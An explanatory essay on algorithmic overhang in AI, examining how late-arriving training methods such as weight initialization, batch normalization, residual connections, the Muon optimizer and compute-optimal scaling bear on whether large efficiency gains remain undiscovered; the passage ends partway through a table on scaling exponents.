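# Delayed algorithmic discoveries and sudden efficiency gains as evidence of algorithmic overhang in AI

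## What an algorithmic overhang is and what would show that one exists

An algorithmic overhang in AI is the gap between what existing hardware could do with the best methods researchers could discover and what it does with the methods they already know. If the gap is wide, a few new ideas could make AI systems much more capable or much cheaper without new chips. Progress depends mostly on building more hardware if the gap is narrow. Nobody can observe the gap directly because it depends on undiscovered methods, so people who argue that it is wide point to indirect evidence. Some techniques that are now standard look simple enough to have been found years earlier. Some models, most famously those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, have also appeared at a fraction of the price observers expected.

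### How a better method acts like extra compute

A language model is a neural network, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it a passage of text, and at each point the formula assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The computer then calculates how to change each parameter to make the actual next token more probable, adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next passage. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

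The usual score is the loss, the average error in predicting held-out text that played no part in the training. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so lower is better. The cost is the training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. A common approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also use, is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. They start from a formula for the loss that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

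L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D grow.

Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. With the constants from 2022, the loss comes to about 2.58, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in thirteen for the right token. Doubling the compute, with the increase divided sensibly between a larger model and more text, lowers the loss to about 2.49, or one in twelve. Such small gains are normal. If a better training method reached 2.49 with the original 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, it would lower the loss by as much as doubling the compute does.

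Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let this gain vary with the amount of compute. They defined f(C) so that the new method using compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method using C. If a training run costs $10 million with the old method and f is 2 at that size, a $5 million run with the new method matches it. If the gain stays at 2 for larger runs, a $10 million run with the new method matches a $20 million run with the old one. Researchers call this larger amount, the actual compute multiplied by the gain, the effective compute.

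The gain is expressed as a function, f, rather than a single number because some gains grow with the size of the run. Suppose f is 2 for an old-method run of $10 million and 4 for one of $40 million. The new method then matches the old $10 million run for $5 million, and the old $40 million run for $10 million. The gain is 2 if we measure how much cheaper the old $10 million result has become, and 4 if we measure what $10 million now buys, and both answers are correct. Similarly, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the measured pace of progress in image recognition can differ by around a factor of ten between an easy performance threshold and a hard one. A gain on one test also need not carry over to others. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on a particular benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the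 compute.

### The gap, and the quarrel over its name

In this unit, the overhang is, at least in principle, the combined compute-equivalent gain of all the undiscovered methods that would improve AI on today's hardware. Gains from different methods do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from a series of known improvements to small language models, they got a factor of 21.7, but when they measured the improvements together, they got 7.9.

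The word "discoverable" matters even more. In the comments on the forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"*, one participant pointed out that with arbitrarily good methods, human-level AI would need very little hardware, so the claim "we already have enough hardware" is uninformative on its own. Another replied that the useful version of the claim concerns insights that are easy to find from where researchers are now. That seems right, and it means the size of an overhang always depends on how much searching one assumes.

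Such a gap was measured in chess after it had closed. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the modern chess program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, so better algorithms were worth about two orders of magnitude of compute, or ten years of hardware progress. The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3,000 on a 1997 Pentium, against 3,400 under tournament conditions in 2020. Hardware from 1994 could therefore have played far better chess than it did at the time. The test doesn't show whether a programmer in 1994 could have written Stockfish, because it runs the finished program on old hardware and leaves out the decades of work that produced it.

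The term "algorithmic overhang" owes something to lsusr, a pseudonymous writer on the discussion forum LessWrong. In *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* (2021), lsusr predicted that the neural networks of the day would never beat human brains at everything, however large they grew, because the brain uses a radically different learning algorithm that gets more out of its data. lsusr expected that algorithm to fit into a handful of scientific papers and to run at scale on silicon within ten years of becoming public. A sequel, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* (2021), reached the same conclusion by considering four things that might be holding back superintelligence (data, hardware, the difficulty of writing the software, and missing theory) and dismissing all but theory. lsusr's dismissal of software difficulty rested on "just gut instinct", and when a commenter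 on the first post asked how sure the predictions were, lsusr answered at least 10%. The forecast of where the missing methods lie has not held up especially well, given how far ordinary neural networks have come since 2021. But it does describe the simplest kind of overhang, in which the hardware already exists and only one idea is missing.

Commenters objected to the name "algorithmic overhang". lsusr had cited a post by the researcher Steven Byrnes, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), which describes the same situation as "a massive hardware overhang". One commenter said the same thing shouldn't have two opposite-sounding names and proposed "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang", which lsusr accepted. Another noted that "hardware overhang" was already more than ten years old. But that term has more than one meaning. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation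 where, when powerful AI software arrives, enough hardware already exists to run many copies at once. Others use it for the room to scale up the largest training runs quickly, which depends on budgets, not undiscovered ideas. "Algorithmic overhang" has the advantage of making clear that algorithms are what is missing.

Byrnes's post, a response to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, also contains the most important disagreement about whether such gaps are likely. One of Cotra's reference points was the computation in a human upbringing, roughly 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds), which would cost about $10 million at 2019 prices. She gave this reference point only 5% weight, partly because it implied that well-funded companies could already have trained a world-changing system, and none had. Byrnes assumed for the sake of argument that the brain runs an unknown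 but comprehensible algorithm, and answered that companies could not have used an algorithm that did not yet exist.

Cotra treats the absence of a discovery as evidence that there is nothing easy to discover, while Byrnes treats it as uninformative. Reasoning like Cotra's also appears in a post in Epoch AI's newsletter: large efficiency gains that need no extra compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have them already. Past delays help test this inference. It is weak if valuable, simple methods have often gone unfound for years while everything needed to find them was available, and much stronger if most of them arrived about as soon as they could have.

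### Three questions for every late discovery

A method's delay is the time between when someone could first have found and used it and when someone did. The second date is usually easy to establish, but the first is counterfactual, and estimating it requires answering three questions.

Whether a late discovery points to an overhang depends partly on whether its prerequisites were in place earlier. A method may need a large body of text, a piece of software, a theoretical result, or a base model, which is a language model that developers have trained only to predict text and that later methods build on. An idea that looks obvious in hindsight may have depended on something that did not exist earlier. In other cases, every prerequisite had been openly available for years.

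Whether the experiment was affordable at the time depends on the cost of the search, which can be far higher than the cost of a single successful run. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments, which compared an older network design with its successor, in three days on eight V100 chips, a model that Nvidia launched in 2017. This was inexpensive, but it only tested an idea that everyone already knew to be good. Whoever finds such an idea first also pays for the failed attempts and for adjusting the settings, since a good idea can look bad with the wrong ones. Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took many years to work out how best to scale up the newer design.

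The size of the gain has to be judged at the compute then available. In the notation above, this means estimating f(C) at the budgets of the earlier date, and today's value of f may be a poor guide to it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, at the old level of compute but helps a lot at a higher one. Researchers who tried such a method early would have had good reason to drop it. If a method could not be found, or did not help, until more compute was available, the case is one of compute gating, and the years before then do not count towards the delay. Sanderson and colleagues caution that an advance need not have begun at the level of compute where it helps. People may well have had the idea on small machines.

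The delay starts on the first date when all three conditions hold. If a method was published in 2022, but the data existed from 2015, the experiment became affordable in 2018, and the gain became worth having in 2020, the delay is two years. Someone who looks only at the data will call it seven, a mistake common in casual talk about "obvious" ideas. A delay matters more when the gain is larger. A method that saves 5% of compute could go unnoticed for a decade and provide very little evidence of an overhang.

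A sudden drop in the compute needed to reach a given performance has to be compared with the usual trend before the same questions apply, because that compute normally falls over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that in language modelling it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly five to fourteen months. At the central rate, a developer who matches a year-old model with a third of its compute has about kept pace with the trend. Only the part of a drop beyond the trend can be evidence of a method that others had overlooked.

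### Why a late discovery can point either way

Suppose researchers discover a method with a fivefold gain three years after they could have. There was an overhang of at least a factor of 5 during those three years, but the late discovery doesn't show how much remains. If all the undiscovered methods, including this one, were together worth a factor of 10, a factor of 2 remains, assuming for simplicity that gains multiply. If they were worth a factor of 1,000, a factor of 200 remains.

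Historical measurements have the same limit. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set the standard in 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Part of that reduction came from AlexNet having been trained longer than necessary; the factor would have been 30 if its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images. By the same after-the-fact measure as in chess, there was therefore a large overhang on 2012 hardware for this task. The figure gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the overhang that remained in 2019.

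The pattern across many discoveries can separate the two cases. A large stock of undiscovered methods should keep yielding late discoveries, and the gains should not shrink much as more people search. The reason for each delay matters too. If a method came late because hardly anyone was working on the problem, and thousands of people work on it now, the episode is a poor guide to the present. If it came late because researchers all copied the same recipe and tested changes one at a time, that may still be delaying discoveries.

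The record is also biased because it contains only ideas that somebody eventually found. It may also be skewed by what developers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past advances may have favoured very large training runs partly because developers expected ever larger runs and looked for methods to suit them. If so, methods that would do most for a fixed amount of hardware have had less attention than the overall research effort suggests, and more of them may remain undiscovered, though how many is disputed.

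## Normalization, initialization and other training tricks that came late

Several techniques that people call surprisingly late solve the same old problem. The numbers passing through a neural network with many layers tend to shrink to nothing or blow up, which makes training fail. Each remedy takes a few lines of code, and researchers published most of them between 2010 and 2019, although they had been training layered networks by the same basic procedure since the 1980s. The apparent delay of twenty years or more shrinks considerably once we consider what each trick required, the resources needed to test it and how much it helped at the time.

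### Why depth was hard

A layer is a row of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights (the adjustable parameters), adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple curve, the activation function. To adjust the weights, the computer works back from the error to the input and computes the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. It multiplies by the same weights on the way back, so both directions are long chains of multiplication.

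If each of 20 layers multiplies the typical size of the signal by 0.8, the output is about 0.012 (0.8^20) times the size of the input. At 1.2 per layer, it is about 38 (1.2^20) times the size. When the gradient shrinks like this, the early layers hardly change during training, and when it grows, the weight updates overshoot and the weights grow without bound.

The activation function can make training even harder. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), is nearly flat at both ends, so a unit operating there passes back almost no gradient.

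### The size of the starting weights

Training starts from random weights, and the developer chooses how large they are. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, derived the size that keeps the signal steady. A unit with n inputs adds up n products, so the variance of its sum (the average squared distance from the mean) is the variance of its inputs times n·Var(W), where Var(W) is the variance of the weights. The signal keeps its size if n·Var(W) = 1. The usual rule of the time drew each weight uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n. That distribution has a variance of 1/(3n), so the signal lost two thirds of its variance at every layer. Going backwards, the number that matters is the number of units the layer feeds into, so Glorot and Bengio settled on a compromise between the two:

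Var(W) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

If all layers have the same width, the new rule makes every starting weight √3 times larger, because the old rule scaled correctly with n but its constant was too small.

They tested it on networks with five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 1,000 units each. With tanh, an S-shaped curve centred on zero, the average factor per layer was about 0.5 under the old rule and about 0.8 under the new one. On an artificial task, naming the shapes in an image, the error fell from 27.2% to 15.6%. The gains were smaller on real data, where the error fell from 1.76% to 1.64% on handwritten digits and from 55.9% to 52.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Sigmoid networks did worse on every task. They got 82.6% of the shapes wrong, compared with 89% for guessing among the nine possible answers.

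The derivation is a page of elementary statistics, so the necessary mathematics was already available. The experiments needed little compute, but that was more of a constraint in earlier years than it seems now. Each network had about 5 million weights and processed about 50 million examples, or roughly 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP. A good desktop computer of the late 1990s, at something like 10^8 FLOP per second, would have needed about six months for a single run. By 2006, at perhaps 10^10 FLOP per second, a run took about two days. Few people wanted five hidden layers before then anyway, so the delay, counted from 2006, was around four years.

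Meanwhile researchers were moving to a simpler activation function, the rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, x). Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't flatten out there. But it outputs zero for about half of its inputs, which halves the average square of the signal. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compensated by doubling the variance of the initial weights, to Var(W) = 2/n. Without this correction, the signal shrinks to 1/√2 of its size at each layer, leaving about 1/2,000 after 22 layers and 1/33,000 after 30. In their tests, a 22-layer network trained under either rule, but a 30-layer network trained only under the new one. On a 14-layer network, the two rules gave nearly the same error (33.8% and 33.9%).

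So the correction made no difference to most networks of its day, and the ones that needed it were very new. The team behind VGG, a leading 2014 image network, had set starting weights at one fixed scale and found that networks with more than about eight convolutional layers (the kind that scan an image for local patterns) had trouble training. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that in one of these networks the gradient shrank by a factor of about 17,000 between the tenth layer and the second. The VGG team worked around this by training a shallower network first and copying its layers into the deeper one. The correction came within about a year of the problem appearing.

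### The detour through pretraining

The VGG workaround resembled layer-by-layer pretraining, a method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2006 and that dominated deep learning for several years. The developer first trains the first layer alone on a substitute task that needs no labels, such as reconstructing its own input. That layer's outputs then serve as training data for the second layer, and so on. Finally, the developer trains the whole network on the real task. Pretraining worked so much better than starting from random weights that many researchers came to believe plain gradient descent could not train deep networks.

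Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, showed that it could. They started from well-scaled random weights and added momentum, which carries part of each adjustment over into the next:

v ← μv − ε · gradient
weights ← weights + v

Here ε is the step size and μ is the fraction of the old velocity v that is kept. With μ = 0.99, adjustments that keep pointing the same way build up to as much as 100 times a single step, while those that flip back and forth cancel out. The test networks had 7 to 11 layers and learned to compress an image into a narrow layer and reconstruct it. Without momentum, the training errors on the three datasets were 0.48, 2.1 and 36.4. With the best settings they were 0.074, 0.73 and 7.7, close to the 0.058, 0.69 and 7.5 of Hessian-free optimization, a far more complicated method. Badly initialized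 networks did not train even with momentum.

This looks like a real delay, since momentum dates from 1964 and the variant that did best here from 1983. The necessary methods were available when the detour began in 2006, but it took seven years for researchers to carefully combine momentum with good starting weights. Sutskever and colleagues attribute the delay to poor starting weights and to an older theory that applied only to the final phase of training, where noise in the gradient cancels the advantage of momentum.

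The detour probably delayed progress by less than seven years, though. Pretraining did work, and Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that better starting weights closed much of the gap to it, but not all. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) presented rectified linear units as another step towards closing the gap, and found that on tasks with large labelled datasets, networks using them reached their best results without pretraining. The same year, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* reported that deep image networks trained on graphics chips by ordinary gradient descent beat shallower ones. More labels and faster chips would have made pretraining unnecessary for many purposes even if nobody had found better starting weights.

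### Normalizing the signal during training

Good starting weights only keep the factors near 1 at the start. Once training changes the weights, the factors can drift. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, corrected the signal continually instead. Developers feed training examples to a network in small batches. For each unit, batch normalization takes the mean and variance of its input over the batch, rescales the input, and then lets the network choose a new scale and offset:

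x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε)
y = γx̂ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β like any other parameters, so the network can recover the original scale if that was best.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on Inception, an image classifier built at Google, where they worked. The original network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. With batch normalization and no other change, it needed 13.3 million. When they also raised the learning rate (the step size) fivefold and made half a dozen smaller adjustments, it needed only 2.1 million. Training therefore took 2.3 times fewer steps with batch normalization alone and about 14 times fewer with the other changes. Some of the adjustments, such as shuffling the images more thoroughly, might have helped the old network too, but the higher learning rate would not have, because it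 sent that network's weights to infinity. An Inception network built with sigmoids never did better than guessing until batch normalization was added, when it reached 69.8%.

The sigmoid result suggests that batch normalization would have been useful in 2006, and perhaps before. Ioffe and Szegedy note that researchers had known since at least 1998 that networks train faster if their inputs have zero mean and unit variance. Extending this to the inputs of every layer seems a short step. Computing power was not an obstacle either. One of their demonstrations trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units on handwritten digits. By the same arithmetic as before, this took about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, or about five hours on that late-1990s desktop. However, if the gradient calculation ignores the normalization, the gradient step can raise an offset that the normalization then subtracts,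 so the offset grows indefinitely while the error stays the same. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up this way in their first experiments. The solution is to differentiate through the normalization as well, which takes some thought but no new mathematics.

Judged only by its prerequisites and the compute it needed, the method was delayed by seventeen years. But it does little for networks with one or two hidden layers, so it seems fairer to count from the revival of deep networks in 2006. That leaves a delay of about nine years, the longest in this group for a method with a large effect.

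Batch normalization has its own weaknesses. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out that it can't work with a batch of one example, and that the statistics of a small batch represent the whole dataset poorly, especially early in training. The paper offered a substitute that calculates the statistics from the weights. The alternative that lasted was layer normalization, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2016. It takes the mean and variance over all the units of a layer for a single example, so the batch no longer matters. RMSNorm, from 2019, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

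x̂_i = x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_n²)/n)

Query-key normalization applies the same idea inside the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A Transformer computes how much one token should draw on another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. If these numbers grow too large, training becomes unstable. Rescaling each list to a fixed magnitude before the multiplication prevents this.

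Almost everything these refinements needed was available when layer normalization appeared. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the published experiments behind RMSNorm used 1.37 × 10^20 FLOP, about as much as training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. This estimate excludes failed and unpublished experiments. RMSNorm came three years after the method it simplifies, but it mainly saves a little computation, so very little efficiency was lost by the delay. On small modern language models, each component of this kind gives a compute-equivalent gain below 2. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* classes layer normalization with the methods that help at any scale. The methods of that class that it tested together gave a combined gain of up to 3.5.

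### Residual connections

Better starting weights and batch normalization finally made it possible to train networks of 30 layers, but adding layers could make results worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%, and did worse even on the images it had trained on. The deeper network should have done at least as well, since its extra layers could simply copy their input. Gradient descent was bad at finding this solution, even though batch normalization kept the gradients from vanishing.

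Their remedy was to add the input of each small group of layers back to its output:

y = F(x) + x

If the layers in F aren't useful, training only has to push F towards zero. Adding the input to F's output uses no extra parameters and almost no extra compute. The error fell from 28.5% to 25.0% at 34 layers but barely changed at 18 layers, from 27.94% to 27.88%.

Shortcuts between distant layers were an old practice, but anyone who had tried residual connections on the networks of 2010 would probably have seen no improvement. Their benefit depended on depth, and training deep networks depended on normalization and proper starting weights, which both appeared in February 2015. The benefit also depended on hardware. Kaiming He and colleagues trained for up to 600,000 batches of 256 images, which for the 34-layer network works out at roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP. A single graphics card of 2010 would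 have needed over a month for that, even at full speed. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" came out in December 2015, and another group published a similar design, highway networks, around the same time, so the delay after February was short.

### A 1989 network with 2022 methods

One experiment shows how much later ideas could improve an early neural network. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training on 7,291 images took three days on a workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on his laptop in 90 seconds. The original data no longer existed, so he shrank digits from a later collection, which may be one reason why his version made 4.1% errors where the 1989 paper reported 5.0%. He then kept the size of the network and replaced the methods step by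 step.

| Version (changes accumulate down to the fifth row) | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 method, rerun | 7,291 | 82 | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function for classification | 7,291 | 87 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a modern optimizer | 7,291 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 7,291 | 32 | 1.59% |
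| 1989 method with more data | 50,000 | 54 | 2.74% |
| All changes with more data | 50,000 | 24 | 1.25% |

Better methods removed 50 of the 82 errors, and more data alone removed 28. Together they removed 58, so the additional data helped only a little once the methods were good. The better methods also needed less computing time than the additional data. The modern recipe runs through the images 80 times instead of 23, which would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve. The old recipe ran for 100 passes on 50,000 images. That is 30 times as many images processed as in the original, or about three months on the 1989 workstation, not counting the work of labelling them.

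The compute-equivalent gain of the new methods can't be sensibly calculated here, because the old recipe would probably never have reached 1.59% error on that network and data, however long it ran. Karpathy found that more passes over the original images didn't help much.

Most of the tricks in this section played no part in Karpathy's improvements to the 1989 network. Swapping tanh for rectified linear units made no real difference by itself. Karpathy noted that residual connections and normalization matter only in much larger networks, so in 1989 those methods were clearly limited by compute. He expected to run out of improvements soon without a bigger computer. The largest single improvement came from shifting the images by a pixel and training for more passes. LeCun could have done that at the time with about a week of computing, and by 1998 his group was training on artificially distorted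 digits. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one, also needed no new hardware, but it arrived only around 2012.

### Training without normalization

Later work has made it doubtful that batch normalization, despite its large effect, was indispensable to deep learning. In 2019 Hongyi Zhang, Yann Dauphin and Tengyu Ma presented Fixup, a rule that scales down the starting weights inside each residual group according to the number of groups in the network. With it they trained residual networks without normalization, and training stayed stable even at 10,000 layers. NFNets, a family of image classifiers that Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, replaced batch normalization with rescaled weights and a cap on the size of each gradient relative to the weights it adjusts. They set a new record on ImageNet,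 the standard image-recognition test, for models trained without extra data. *Transformers without Normalization*, by Jiachen Zhu and colleagues (2025), replaced the normalization layers with a scaled tanh(αx), where α is learned, and the models did as well as before or better.

Like scaled starting weights and normalization, each of these replacements keeps the signal at a reasonable size, so the tricks can largely substitute for one another. Listing them as separate late discoveries, each with its own delay and gain, counts much of the same gain several times. The 2.3- to 14-fold gain from batch normalization also overstates what the field would have lost without it, since other remedies would have provided part of that gain, presumably with more tuning.

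The replacements for normalization also came late. Fixup used only tools available in 2015, and tanh, which another replacement uses, is older than deep learning. But normalization already worked by the time they arrived, and a new method that only matches a working one adds little, so long delays of this kind are poor evidence of an overhang.

### Muon

A more recent candidate comes from optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes of the weights. Since the mid-2010s most developers have used Adam or its descendant AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight separately. In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon, which treats the weights between two layers as a single matrix. It starts from the momentum adjustment G for that matrix and breaks it into separate directions of change, G = USVᵀ, where S holds the strength of each direction. It then replaces G with UVᵀ,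 so that all directions have equal strength. Jordan noticed that ordinary adjustments consist almost entirely of a few dominant directions, and he suspects that the weak ones matter for learning too. An exact decomposition would be far too slow, so Muon approximates it by repeating the following step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

With suitable constants a, b and c, this pushes every strength towards 1 using only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly.

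The optimizer Muon trains language models about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. On a server with eight chips, Muon brought a model with 1.5 billion parameters to the level of the largest GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) in 10 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for a tuned AdamW. According to the project's GitHub page, Muon makes over 30% more progress per training example. A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible provides better evidence than the developers' own comparison. Muon improved the contest record by a factor of 1.35, and the next twelve records, set by seven different researchers, all used it, although contestants had every reason to switch back if they could do better with AdamW. PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, now includes Muon, with an option that follows the Chinese company Moonshot's version for language models. The project's entry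 on PyPI, an index of Python software, lists Moonshot's Kimi lab as a user for large-scale training.

The ingredients were old. Mathematicians described the repeated step around 1970, and David Carlson and colleagues equalized gradients across directions in 2015, using a slower method and no momentum. In 2022 another group added momentum, but applied it after the equalizing step instead of before, and reported that a well-tuned standard optimizer beat their method.

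The delay was nearer five years than nine, because Muon only became worthwhile for language models in about 2019. Its extra computation, as a fraction of the computation in a training step, is at most 5m/B, where m is the width of the layer and B the number of tokens in a batch. With a width of 1,000 and 2,500 tokens per batch, plausible numbers for a language model of 2015, Muon could have added up to twice the computation of the step itself to save about a quarter of the steps. With the half a million tokens per batch that OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, the overhead is around 1%. During the delay, developers spent more and more on the runs that Muon speeds up. But a 1.3-fold gain amounts to about three months of progress at the usual rate at which the compute needed to train language models falls.

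## Compute-optimal scaling: how the balance of model size and data was wrong for two years

From 2020 to 2022, developers gave the largest language models too many parameters and too little text because the best published advice on dividing a computing budget between the two was wrong. Correcting this mistake required no new method, whereas Muon and the normalization tricks change how a network trains.

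Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP, because each token requires about 2N FLOP to process and another 4N to compute the gradient. For a fixed C, choosing N therefore also determines D. A model that is too small lacks capacity however much text it sees, while one that is too large gets too little training to make use of its parameters.

### Two rules for the same budget

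Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published the first widely used rule for balancing model size and data in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size N grows with compute C as N ∝ C^0.73, which leaves the amount of data D growing as D ∝ C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

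In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should grow at about the same rate, both with the square root of training compute. With ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times larger. At the compute budgets of the time, this meant roughly 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, DeepMind's own Gopher on 1.1, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model on 0.5.

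### Deriving the best split

The formula for the loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, is enough to find the optimum. With the budget fixed, D = C/(6N), so

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, the error from the model's limited size and the error from limited data are in a fixed proportion, and they are equal if α = β. Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving for N gives

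N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

so N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Equal exponents mean that size and data grow in step. Kaplan's 0.73 would require β to be 2.7 times α.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to their training runs and got α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes N grow as C^0.46. They also estimated the optimum in two ways that don't depend on the formula. In the first, they trained each model size for four different lengths and found which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. This gave an exponent of 0.50. In the second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and found the size that minimized the loss at each budget. This gave an exponent of 0.49. Altogether they trained more than 400 models.

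GPT-3 shows the size of the correction. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 120N², so the same compute would train a model with N = √(3.15 × 10^23/120), or about 51 billion parameters, on 1.0 trillion tokens. With the best available constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.01 for the original split and 1.99 for the new one. E accounts for 1.82 of each, so the part that training can reduce falls from 0.191 to 0.175. A developer using the better split would reach GPT-3's loss with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.6. GPT-3 also takes 3.4 times as much compute to run as the 51-billion-parameter model.

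### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind tested its rule at full scale. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For about the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better nearly everywhere:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
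| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early, without using more training compute than its predecessor.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split, though, because Chinchilla also used the optimizer AdamW instead of Adam and kept a more precise copy of its weights. An appendix to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* shows that these two changes clearly helped a model of 680 million parameters, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead. The appendix also reports a better-controlled experiment. At 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and DeepMind's gives 2.86 billion. DeepMind trained models of 4.74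 billion and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Why the first rule was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models for 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or 131 billion tokens in all. They estimated the loss of a shorter run by reading the loss partway through a long one. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed this shortcut for the error in the scaling exponent. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which noticeably improves the loss. A model measured partway through a long run hasn't had that improvement, so it looks worse than one whose schedule ended there. The explanation was plausible, and Hoffmann and colleagues did show that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the exponent.

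In 2024 Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested it. They rebuilt Kaplan's set-up as closely as they could, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and corrected one suspect at a time. For each stage they fitted the exponent and extrapolated to the best size at Chinchilla's budget:

| Set-up | Exponent for N | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
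|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Counting the cost of the last layer | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shortening the warmup as well | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run as well | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

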